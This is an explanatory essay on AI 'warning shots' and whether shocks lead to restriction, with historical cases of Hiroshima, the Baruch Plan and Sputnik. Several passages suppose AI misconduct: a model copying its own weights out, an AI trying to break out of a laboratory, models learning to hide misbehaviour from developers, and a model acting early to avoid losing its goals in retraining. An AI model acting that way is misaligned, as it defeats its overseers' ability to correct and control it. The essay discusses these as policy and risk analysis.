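# AI warning shots and international responses: past cases and the difficulty of testing predictions

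## What a warning shot is and what people expect of it

In writing about artificial intelligence, a warning shot is an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger evident to people who can act on it. The term comes from the naval custom of firing across another ship's bow before firing at it. Writers on AI policy apply it to accidents, near misses and startling demonstrations that might persuade governments and companies to restrain the technology while they still can. The larger danger they have in mind comes from transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many writers refer instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across all intellectual work, or to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds them.

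People take the idea seriously because governments tend to regulate after something has gone wrong. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a visible failure would let advocates ask officials to respond to an actual event instead of a forecast. Pauses, limits on deployment and compulsory oversight might then become open to discussion. Some developers reason the same way. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, whose support for much stronger rules depended on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" than he saw at the time.

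An intervention is an act by companies, states or international bodies meant to change the pace or direction of AI development. For example, after a cyberattack that relied on AI, a government might ban the training of larger models, pay for better network defences, or fund a crash programme to build a stronger model than its rivals have. Only the ban is a restrictive response, meaning one that limits the technology itself. This distinction matters for predictions because some response to a shocking event is nearly certain, but a restrictive one is not.

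Authors who disagree about warning shots are often talking about different events. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long analysis of AI risk in 2022, uses the term for misbehaviour by comparatively weak systems that people notice and correct. In a comment on lc's *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that calls for a halt to frontier AI development, defined it as an event in which people perceive AI to have caused a very large amount of destruction. If a laboratory caught a model lying during a test, that would be a warning shot by Carlsmith's definition but not by Bensinger's.

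Warning shots can be divided into three kinds. The most obvious kind is actual harm, where people die or a service they depend on fails, and an AI system played a material part. In a near miss, a system does something dangerous but someone stops it before it causes damage, as when a developer catches a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside computer. A demonstration shows, without necessarily hurting anyone, that a system can do something people had thought remote. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, describes first seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation as a warning shot that worked, because it led her to leave her job in another field and start the group within months.

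Each kind of warning shot tends to fail in a different way. Harm has emotional force, but people explain it in conflicting ways, and if it is large, the emergency takes up everyone's attention. After a near miss, some observers conclude that disaster was close and others that the safeguards worked. A demonstration of power can attract investors as readily as it alarms regulators. Actual events also mix the kinds. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, counts the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face among the less harmful examples.

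John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives political scientists' standard account of how such events come to matter. It describes three largely independent streams: problems that officials recognise, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and the balance of organised interests. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, keep a proposal ready and present it as a solution to whatever problem has just become pressing. The window closes when officials feel they have dealt with the matter, when the costs become clear, or when another crisis draws attention away. On this account a disaster supplies only the recognised problem, so it leads to new policy only if someone has already written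 a proposal and someone in power wants it.

### From the event to a lasting restriction

For a warning shot to end in a lasting limit on AI development, six things have to go right:

1. The event happens while restriction could still prevent the larger danger.
2. The public or officials notice it and think it important.
3. They attribute it to AI. Attribution means establishing, to the satisfaction of those who must act, what caused the event.
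4. They want to restrict AI development, rather than speed it up or merely guard against its effects.
5. A workable policy is ready for them to adopt.
6. The policy holds against lobbying, evasion and foreign competition.

Attributing a disaster to an AI is harder than it sounds. Elmore imagines an AI system that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad firmware update, and lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators establish the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still following the story don't believe the finding. A commenter on lc's post describes a similar scenario in which a nuclear warhead explodes in a city, and a year later experts still disagree about whether an AI, human hackers,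 terrorists or an accident caused it.

Even a correctly attributed warning shot may not lead to restriction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a game-theoretic reason. In a simplified form of its argument, two developers race for a prize. Let V be the value of winning, S the value of coming second, D the loss each would suffer in a catastrophe that strikes both, and q the probability of that catastrophe. Leading is then worth V − qD and following is worth S − qD, so the advantage of leading is V − S, which does not depend on D. A warning shot that convinces both developers that D is larger than they thought therefore does not change their incentive to race. If each developer also thinks its rival is more reckless, it expects the probability of catastrophe to be higher when the rival leads (q_rival) than when it leads itself (q_self). The advantage of leading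 becomes V − S + (q_rival − q_self)D, which grows with D, so the warning speeds up the race. The paper concludes that a warning shot works only if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance through liability rules. This result depends on the paper's assumptions, including that the prize goes almost entirely to the winner and that the loser suffers equally in the catastrophe.

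A policy may also not last. Another commenter on lc's post expects a warning shot to shut down the most advanced projects for a while, after which new ones will start abroad or in secret. The commenter thinks the world would end up better off only if countries suppressed AI projects at least as forcefully as they have fought nuclear proliferation.

### MIRI's criteria and verdicts

In August 2026 MIRI published a framework that divides most of this chain more finely, into eight criteria, none of which covers whether a policy lasts. The event must be plausible and must happen while there is still time for prevention. It must also be visceral, sudden and unexpected. Suddenness matters because people get used to harm that grows slowly, and unexpectedness matters because someone who had fully predicted an event has no reason to change any belief when it occurs. The attribution criterion requires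 only that people perceive AI as materially involved, whether or not it was. The event must also cause backlash, which means hostility to continued AI development rather than enthusiasm for it or investment in society's defences. The last criterion is response availability, which means that a well-formed policy with well-placed advocates exists. MIRI leaves this criterion out of its grading because it depends little on the type of event.

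MIRI then gave each type of event a coarse grade of pass, uncertain or fail on the criteria. An AI-aided pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, which is why it comes up so often in these discussions. It does badly on attribution because investigators often fail to settle where a pandemic began, and a pathogen designed with AI help might show no sign of it. A company's records of conversations with its model could prove AI's role, but the company may not have kept them, may prefer to hide them, or may have only a fragment if the attacker spread the work over several accounts and models. A backlash against AI is also doubtful, since AI would probably help develop treatments, and the pandemic would then be an argument for more AI. Timing is uncertain because a severe pandemic could absorb governments' attention without slowing AI development much.

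Military uses of AI are also poor candidates for a warning shot. The American armed forces have been building up their Maven system, which combines sensor data with AI models to find targets, since 2017. MIRI estimates that it has 80,000 users and says that adding language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. These changes came gradually and largely out of public view, and the officers who use Maven see it as an advantage. Footage of armed robots would be frightening, especially if police used them against a crowd in a wealthy democracy. But Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026, and the press covered robotic assaults of this kind as defence industry news. People might also blame the robot's manufacturer or the police department rather than the companies that develop the underlying AI. MIRI's last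 military case is AI-written drone software that lets one aircraft beat ten running the previous best program. This might alarm people in national security, but they would probably want the software for themselves.

For attacks on critical infrastructure, MIRI draws on two older incidents that did not involve AI. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little impression outside the security profession. In 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol to the south-eastern United States, shut it down after a ransomware attack. The attack did no physical damage, but it led to queues, panic buying and White House involvement. Disruption of daily life seems to matter more than technical sophistication. Attributing an attack to AI would be comparatively easy, because its speed would show that it was automated or the model's developer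 would report it. But the attack would be less surprising after years of warnings, and it would provoke less backlash against AI because the obvious remedy for AI-aided attack is AI-aided defence. If a hostile state were responsible, people would direct their anger at that state.

MIRI concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response, and that nobody should wait for one. The grades are the judgement of people who already favour an immediate halt, so a response passes only if it restrains development enough to reduce the risk of extinction. Someone content with licensing or slower releases could accept every observation above and still pass more of the cases. But under either standard, every type of event MIRI examined has the same weakness, which is that the harm or the display of power also gives someone a reason to want more AI.

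### What happens when one multiplies the links

A chain of conditions invites arithmetic. Take an event that has come in time, and assign purely illustrative probabilities to the other five links: 0.7 that people notice it, 0.6 that they attribute it to AI, 0.5 that they want restriction, 0.4 that a policy is ready and 0.5 that the policy holds. Then

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.042,

or about 4%. Raise each factor by 0.15, a change well within what any honest estimator would admit as error, and the product is 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.65, about 15%. An adjustment too small to argue over at any single link has more than tripled the answer.

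A worse problem than imprecision is that the multiplication is valid only if each factor is the probability of that link *given that all the earlier ones have held*. People asked for five numbers usually supply something closer to averages over all events, and the links are correlated. Suppose that half of all events are stark and half are murky. For stark events, let the five probabilities be 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.85, and for murky ones 0.45, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.15. The averages are the original five numbers. But all five links now hold for about 46% of stark events and almost no murky ones, so the overall probability is about 23%, more than five times the result of multiplying the averages. Correlation can also lower the probability. A pandemic or a war is certain to get noticed, and for the same reason it may leave no one with the time or the wish to restrict AI.

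The product also covers only one event and one route to restriction. With five independent events, each with a 4.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.958⁵, or about 19%; at 15% each it is about 55%. Independence is again doubtful, because a public that ignored four incidents may ignore the fifth, or the four may have given advocates time to prepare a bill. Restriction could also come without a disaster. *Warning shots* mentions job losses, public statements by experts and the slow spread of concern as possible causes of a political will to stop. A low product is therefore a reason to doubt that a particular event will lead to restriction by a particular route, but it is not an estimate of the overall chance of restriction.

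### Will anyone agree that it is an alarm?

The oldest argument about warning shots concerns whether people notice them. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups of three students did not react to the smoke or report it, even when it made them cough. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, attributes this to fear of looking foolish. He argues that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people leave the building when they hear it because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else knows about the possible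 fire, so nobody loses face by walking out.

Yudkowsky argued that AI will only ever give ambiguous signs that general intelligence is near. When a machine does something that seemed to require general intelligence, critics can always answer that the task was easier than it looked, and they are sometimes right. Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997 mostly taught people that narrow methods suffice for chess. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky therefore expected that no sign short of a working AGI would convince everyone. He also proposed a "law of continued failure", which holds that an institution that makes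 a gross and obvious mistake will not become competent because of one bad outcome, since an institution able to learn that well probably wouldn't have made the mistake.

*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes warning shots from fire alarms. A typical warning shot is an AI that tries to break out of a laboratory. A typical fire alarm would be a milestone, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if everyone had already agreed that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after it. Yudkowsky's claim is only about fire alarms, but it is relevant to warning shots too, because people can dispute what a misbehaving system means at least as easily as they can dispute what a medal means.

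Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that relieving embarrassment is only one of several ways alarms work. An alarm can also lend authority to a course of action. Most of these mechanisms work by degrees, so worry about AI can gradually become respectable as prominent people speak up and surveys of researchers report figures such as a 5% chance of extinction. She also looked at risks that societies treated with considerable caution, including the ozone hole, recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons, and found no single moment when concern became acceptable. If alarms are partly social devices, people could try to build one.

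Later events support Yudkowsky on one point and Grace on another. As Yudkowsky expected, no general agreement followed when machines passed most of the tests that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including Go, the Turing test and making art. But his gloomier inference, that people would go on feeling unable to act, fits poorly with *Warning shots*, whose author has watched concern grow for more than fifteen years, and very fast since the start of 2026. It seems that people can take a danger seriously without agreeing on when it will arrive, which is roughly what Grace proposed.

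### Would a disaster curtail research?

In June 2022 lc, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, disputed an argument then popular among people worried about AI, that because governments did little about pandemics after COVID-19, they would do little about AI after an AI disaster. lc replied that most people regard a pandemic as a natural event in which the only human failures are boring institutional ones, whereas an AI disaster would be blamed on a company, very likely a technology giant that politicians and journalists already enjoy attacking. lc thought a better comparison was the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which did not conclusively kill anyone but, by lc's account, led to rules that made new American nuclear plants uneconomic. If the press could blame one laboratory for millions of deaths, lc expected a near shutdown of AI research. The response would resemble the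 one to the attacks of 11 September 2001 in being very large, wasteful and partly aimed at the wrong target. However, lc doubted that such an accident would happen, because an AI able to cause it could probably kill everyone.

Bensinger thought the claim was too confident. He wrote that a warning shot could delay AGI but could also hasten it, for example by convincing everybody that AI is powerful and deserves more money. According to another reply, the outcome depends on hardware. If AGI needs specialised chips that only large corporations can afford, regulation could restrict it as much as it did reactors, but if AGI runs on an old laptop, regulation will be about as ineffective as the laws against strong encryption. A third reply listed differences between reactors and pandemics that have nothing to do with blame, such as the strength of the anti-nuclear lobby and the fact that a country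 can prevent meltdowns on its own soil without other countries' help. lc conceded that several factors were involved.

Four months later, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued the opposite in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). In early 2021 he had advised colleagues to treat biosecurity after COVID-19 as a practice run and see whether they could win a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more transmissible or more lethal. Few people have an economic stake in that research, whereas enormous commercial interests favour rapid AI development. The argument for expecting catastrophe from AI is also more abstract. By his account the effort achieved approximately nothing, so he saw little reason to expect success in the harder case of AI.

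He considered two reasons his argument might be wrong. One is that AI might need only small and imprecise government action, a view he said he did not really understand. The other is that advisers who care about catastrophic risk were too junior in 2021 and would have more influence after another twenty years. He had some sympathy for this but doubted that good advisers make much difference. Critics replied that he had generalised from one case, and pointed to strong government action on the Y2K computer bug, loose nuclear material after the Soviet collapse and the tracking of asteroids. A policy professional noted that activists normally allow six to ten years to get a significant law passed. Another reader pointed out that a scare might lead AI companies to slow down even if policy did not change.

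lc and Soares disagree less than their titles suggest. lc predicts a heavy and clumsy reaction, and agreed in the comments that it would not amount to handling the problem well. Soares denies that governments will become sane, which is compatible with such a reaction. In practice, they disagree about whether a visible culprit changes how forcefully governments respond. They also disagree about whether a crude delay is worth having, which depends on whether anyone would use the extra time to make AI safer.

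### How many warnings, and of what use

Carlsmith thinks warnings are more valuable the earlier they come, because early systems are easier to control and researchers have longer to respond. He gives three reasons for not relying on them. First, people may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. For example, a developer who penalises a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies the developer would detect. Second, actors with a higher tolerance for risk, or more to gain, may continue anyway, much as emissions kept rising long after scientists reached a consensus on climate change. Third, a more capable system can better predict which behaviour people will notice and punish, so visible misbehaviour should become rarer as capabilities grow, whether or not the systems have become safer. If incidents stopped after a series of scares, observers could not tell from that alone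 whether developers had fixed the fault or the models had learned to conceal it.

*Preparing for a warning shot* gives reasons to expect more warnings than this. Companies retrain and replace their models every few months, and a model that expects to lose its goals in the next round might make a clumsy attempt early. Abilities are also uneven, so a system that is very good at one task may overestimate its ability at another and fail in public. These points are compatible with Carlsmith's, which concern what happens as systems improve. Together they suggest that warnings could be common for a time and then stop.

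Warnings from weak systems can also teach people the wrong lesson. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that a superintelligence would leave no survivors to learn from its mistakes, so any disaster that serves as a warning must come from a much less capable AI. If a terrorist built a bioweapon with a model's help, companies could say that the model had been too stupid to see through the request and that the remedy was a smarter one. The supplement also contrasts AI with spaceflight. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes to particular wires and materials because they understood every part of the craft. Developers who see a model misbehave cannot trace the cause that precisely, and they retrain the model until the behaviour is rare.

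Elmore thinks that hoping for a disaster is callous and also misunderstands how people change their minds. She writes that ChatGPT affected her as it did because she already knew what linguists had thought machines could not do and what it would mean if they were wrong. She compares this to one event knocking over a long row of dominoes that she had spent years setting up. Without the row, an alarming event is a single domino falling. So the effect of a warning shot will be proportional to the persuasion that came before it, and campaigners would do that same work if they expected no warning. The If Anyone Builds It supplement makes a similar point about the Iraq war. Members of the American government who already wanted to topple Saddam Hussein had, in Kingdon's terms, a policy waiting. They used the September 11 attacks as their opportunity, even though the attacks had little to do with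 him.

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that uncertainty about how people will respond to an incident is a reason to prepare for one. If the response could easily be good or bad, a modest effort beforehand may be enough to make it good, for example by getting people to state in advance what they would count as a warning and what they would do about it. This view is more hopeful than Soares's and calls for much the same work as Elmore's, but it makes sense only if responses really could easily go either way.

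*Warning shots* questions whether the discussion relies on the wrong precedents. It argues that politicians could wait for a reactor accident or a terrorist attack before acting because their own lives were not clearly at stake. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, and one who grasped this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war. The post prefers the parallel of nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. One reader objected that most people form such beliefs from vivid experience and seldom from argument. Another difficulty with the parallel is that the governments that recognised the potential of nuclear weapons began building them.

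## Hiroshima and Sputnik: two shocks that led to arms races

The American atomic bomb was the result of a warning. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, drafted a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, which told President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build an extremely powerful bomb. Fear of a German bomb was the main reason American scientists pressed for an American one, although the German project made little progress. By the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, Szilard and some of his colleagues were trying to prevent another arms race.

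### What the scientists foresaw

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and begin talks on international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written with AI in mind, recount that Bohr left thinking he had persuaded Roosevelt, but had mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

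In June 1945 Szilard sat on a seven-member committee, chaired by the physicist James Franck, at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) told the War Department that the United States could not protect its lead by any of the obvious means. Secrecy would fail within a few years because Russian physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, would surely find some of its own. A larger stockpile would not help much either, since an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first and without warning. The committee predicted that an arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other countries would need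 three or four years to overcome the American head start.

They therefore advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning. They said the United States should first demonstrate it to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, and offer to renounce it if other countries would join in supervising a ban. If no agreement was possible, they thought even a demonstration might be unwise, because rivals who had to guess whether such a weapon worked would enter the race later and less willingly. Military censors inked out some of the report's sentences. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

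The committee's timetable was good, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The committee was less accurate about motives. Franck and colleagues thought every great power would dread nuclear war so much that only mistrust, not a lack of desire, could prevent an agreement. But Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on later historians, write that Stalin showed little fear of the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race, and expected to catch up or to compensate with larger conventional forces.

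### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

Hiroshima made radical proposals respectable for a time. Many people in 1945 and 1946 believed that any future great war would wipe out cities, and the Second World War had left them with little faith in ordinary diplomacy. Governments were already founding new international bodies, and the atomic scientists, suddenly famous, lobbied hard. Zaidi and Dafoe think these conditions explain how influential Americans came to consider giving up the bomb while no other country had it. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly authorised it in January 1946.

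The American delegate to this commission would need a proposal, so on 7 January James Byrnes, the secretary of state, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee delegated the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the leading physicist among them. They finished on 16 March, and their work became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

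In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that the approach most people then favoured, a treaty outlawing the bomb with inspectors to enforce it, would fail. Making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs involve many of the same steps, so an inspector would have to judge what a government intended to do with a legal plant. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as meters, and few able scientists would want the job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and could not look for a kind of factory they had never heard of. Worst of all, each country would suspect its neighbours of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

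Uranium is the only material found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful for bombs only if one already has uranium. The consultants could therefore identify a fairly small set of dangerous activities: mining and refining these ores, enriching uranium, running reactors that make plutonium, and researching atomic explosives. They proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own and run all of them. Countries and companies would keep the rest under licence, including small research reactors, medical isotopes and some power stations.

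This arrangement makes cheating much easier to detect. If only the Authority may mine uranium, then any other uranium mine is a violation, and nobody has to work out what its owners intend to do with the ore. The Authority's engineers would also know the field at least as well as anyone trying to deceive them. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil, none would gain a decisive advantage. Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the plan notes that enforcement relied on openness and on cooperation between the Americans and Soviets, instead of immediate punishment.

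The United States would give up its secrets in stages. It would first release enough for other governments to judge whether the plan could work. Acheson's committee estimated that this information might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. Most of the remaining science would follow once the Authority existed, then industrial know-how, and finally the design of the bomb. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, and Acheson's committee said explicitly that the decision would remain with the American government.

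The Acheson-Lilienthal plan also relied on a doubtful technique called denaturing. The licensed power stations were to burn uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope that made it unsuitable for explosives. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a country could reverse this, but thought it would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one station into a few bombs. Other scientists objected as soon as the report came out. In a press notice of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the State Department announced that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had called together leading project scientists to assess how much safety denaturing gave. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the planners had relied too heavily on a speculative technical fix.

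### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier trusted by Congress and conservatives, to present the American position, and gave him the power to shape it. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He opened his address to the UN commission on 14 June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

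Baruch kept the Authority but changed its terms. In the best-known change, a country that broke the rules would face "immediate and certain" punishment, as quoted by OSTI, the American Energy Department's information office, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect the offender. Baruch also left mining and refining to private industry under the Authority's supervision, although the consultants had most wanted these activities in international hands. He made a survey of Soviet uranium resources the first step, before the United States revealed anything comparable.

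The public argument was mostly about the veto, which several critics thought was a distraction. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they judged necessary, even by going to war, without asking the Security Council. His more serious objection was to the order of the steps. He thought the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the United States didn't know about its uranium and its scientific progress, and Baruch was asking for both kinds of information before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn where the Soviet mines were and then abandon the plan and keep its bombs.

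On 19 June, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded with a plan that reversed the order of the American one. He proposed a convention banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, under which states would destroy their existing bombs within three months of its entering into force. Only then would governments discuss how to verify compliance. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Six governments backed the American plan at the same meeting. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* that the Soviet press printed most of Gromyko's speech two days later, though it had not yet told its readers what Baruch had proposed.

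The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed mainly about which of them should be vulnerable first. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspection while the United States still had the only bombs, whereas the Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs while nobody could check what the Soviet Union was building. Any plan with stages leaves one side vulnerable for a time, and two governments that distrust each other will argue over which side that should be.

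That autumn the Soviet Union moved slightly toward accepting inspection, at least on paper. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes newly available cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, had complained that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November Molotov suggested adding permanent international control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. But in late October Molotov had also told the General Assembly that Baruch's plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly, and that the other side might get atomic bombs of its own, "and perhaps something else". At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet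 Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the vote had no practical effect. The commission kept meeting without reaching agreement until it dissolved in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, had far weaker powers than the Authority that Oppenheimer and the others had designed.

### Could any version have succeeded?

People who regret the outcome can point to many mistakes. Baruch knew little about atomic energy and appointed advisers who knew little more. Byrnes had offended powerful senators by leaving them out of his diplomacy in late 1945. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, came to support a direct agreement with the Soviet Union only in September 1945, just before he retired. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published *The Baruch Plan* as the United States prepared for a second round of talks on limiting strategic arms.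 Its preface calls the plan an early and serious attempt and presents the reasons for its failure as lessons for the negotiators, which makes sense only if better diplomacy could have made a difference.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that international control of atomic weapons could have succeeded. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have prevented it. By mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement, and both governments were negotiating for propaganda purposes. American support had always been weak. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and he controlled the information that might have proved him wrong, so officials who believed him saw little danger in an arms race. The discovery of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 destroyed much of the public's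 goodwill. The two governments also had incompatible needs. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb, and Stalin opposed foreign inspectors in any case.

The Soviet programme is the strongest evidence for the pessimistic view. Stalin began a crash effort to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. This is not conclusive, since a government may build a weapon partly to bargain with it. Forty years later, however, Gromyko, as quoted by the Wilson Center, was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Gromyko was speaking from memory, but he had negotiated for the Soviet side.

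Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the result might have changed under conditions Baruch could not have created by redrafting his plan: a Soviet Union content with junior status, much less conflict over Europe and Asia, rough equality in both nuclear and conventional arms, or leaders far more worried about the long run. One historian they cite speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the episode is a single case, that one large accident could have changed its outcome, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

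Almost all of this evidence concerns 1946. It is strong evidence against the idea that a fairer Baruch Plan would have succeeded, but it is less relevant to Bohr's proposal to approach the Soviet Union in 1944, when it was still a wartime ally and nobody had used the bomb. Nobody tried that, so we can say at most that success looks unlikely given Stalin's attitude to foreign inspection.

The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Alarm also led some American generals, some journalists and the philosopher Bertrand Russell to argue for an alternative to both arms control and an arms race, which was to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. The public did not want another war, and the United States had too few bombs to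 fight one this way. One American war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

Zaidi and Dafoe are cautious about applying this history to AI. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, whereas companies develop AI and sell it everywhere. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which better AI stops adding much. They also judged the great powers of 2021 to be less opposed in ideology and better informed about each other than those of 1946. The comparison most weakens the view that fear is enough for an agreement, because the negotiators of 1946 had photographs of two destroyed cities and still preferred to keep or build the weapon.

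### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik 1, a metal sphere of about 84 kilograms with a radio transmitter inside. It harmed no one, and American officials tried to play it down. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett, the Navy's head of research, dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", and President Eisenhower told reporters that it did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". They had some grounds for calm. An Army rocket had come close to orbital speed a year earlier, and the administration had assigned the first American satellite to a slower Navy programme. Eisenhower also had intelligence from secret flights over Soviet territory, which he could not mention in public.

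Their reassurance did not work. Most Americans had been vaguely aware that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and, in August 1957, an intercontinental missile, but they still generally believed that the United States led in technology. Now anyone with a suitable radio could hear a Soviet satellite passing overhead, and the rocket that had launched it could presumably carry a warhead. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, which weighed half a tonne and carried a dog. On 6 December the US Navy's rocket rose about a metre and exploded in front of the television cameras.

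The US government then moved quickly. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), with an initial appropriation of $520 million, to keep the country from being surprised by a rival's technology again. Eisenhower signed the law creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) in July, and NASA opened on 1 October, three days before the first anniversary of Sputnik's launch. NASA took over an older aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff and an annual budget of $100 million, and by the mid-1960s it was spending more than $5 billion a year. In September 1958 the National Defense Education Act authorised roughly a billion dollars for student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages.

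Much of this money went to ideas that predated Sputnik. Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the war, had proposed a national science foundation in 1945, with a first budget of $33.5 million. The National Science Foundation received only $3.5 million for its first full year. Its budget grew to about $40 million by 1958, and Congress gave it $134 million for 1959. Supporters of federal aid to students had also been promoting bills for years. This fits Kingdon's description of a policy window, except that the ready proposals were all for doing more. Sputnik's effect is easy to exaggerate, though. Federal spending on education in 1960 was almost six times its 1953 level, but that comparison starts four years before the satellite's launch.

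### How alarm speeds up a race

In both cases, the key decision-makers concluded that the danger was a rival's lead. Stalin took Hiroshima to mean that a rival had a decisive weapon, and he ordered a crash programme the same month. Britain restarted its own project. After the Soviet test of 1949, the United States developed a hydrogen bomb and tested it in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own equivalent in November 1955. Fear of a German bomb in 1939 had led to the first bomb in the same way. People who fear a rival's lead, rather than the technology itself, respond to a more frightening demonstration by wanting more of the technology at home, not less of it everywhere.

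Racing is also easier to arrange than restraint. Congress could create NASA without Soviet consent, but Baruch's plan needed the consent of the government it was meant to constrain. In January 1946, Groves told Congress that the choice was between an enforceable world agreement and American supremacy, and that if there were to be atomic weapons, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". Many people who sincerely preferred an agreement could accept this reasoning, and it led them to support the race as soon as the talks stalled. The spending then creates agencies, laboratories and contractors with reasons to keep it going, and the buildup alarms the rival in turn. Game theorists have since modelled a similar spiral among AI developers.

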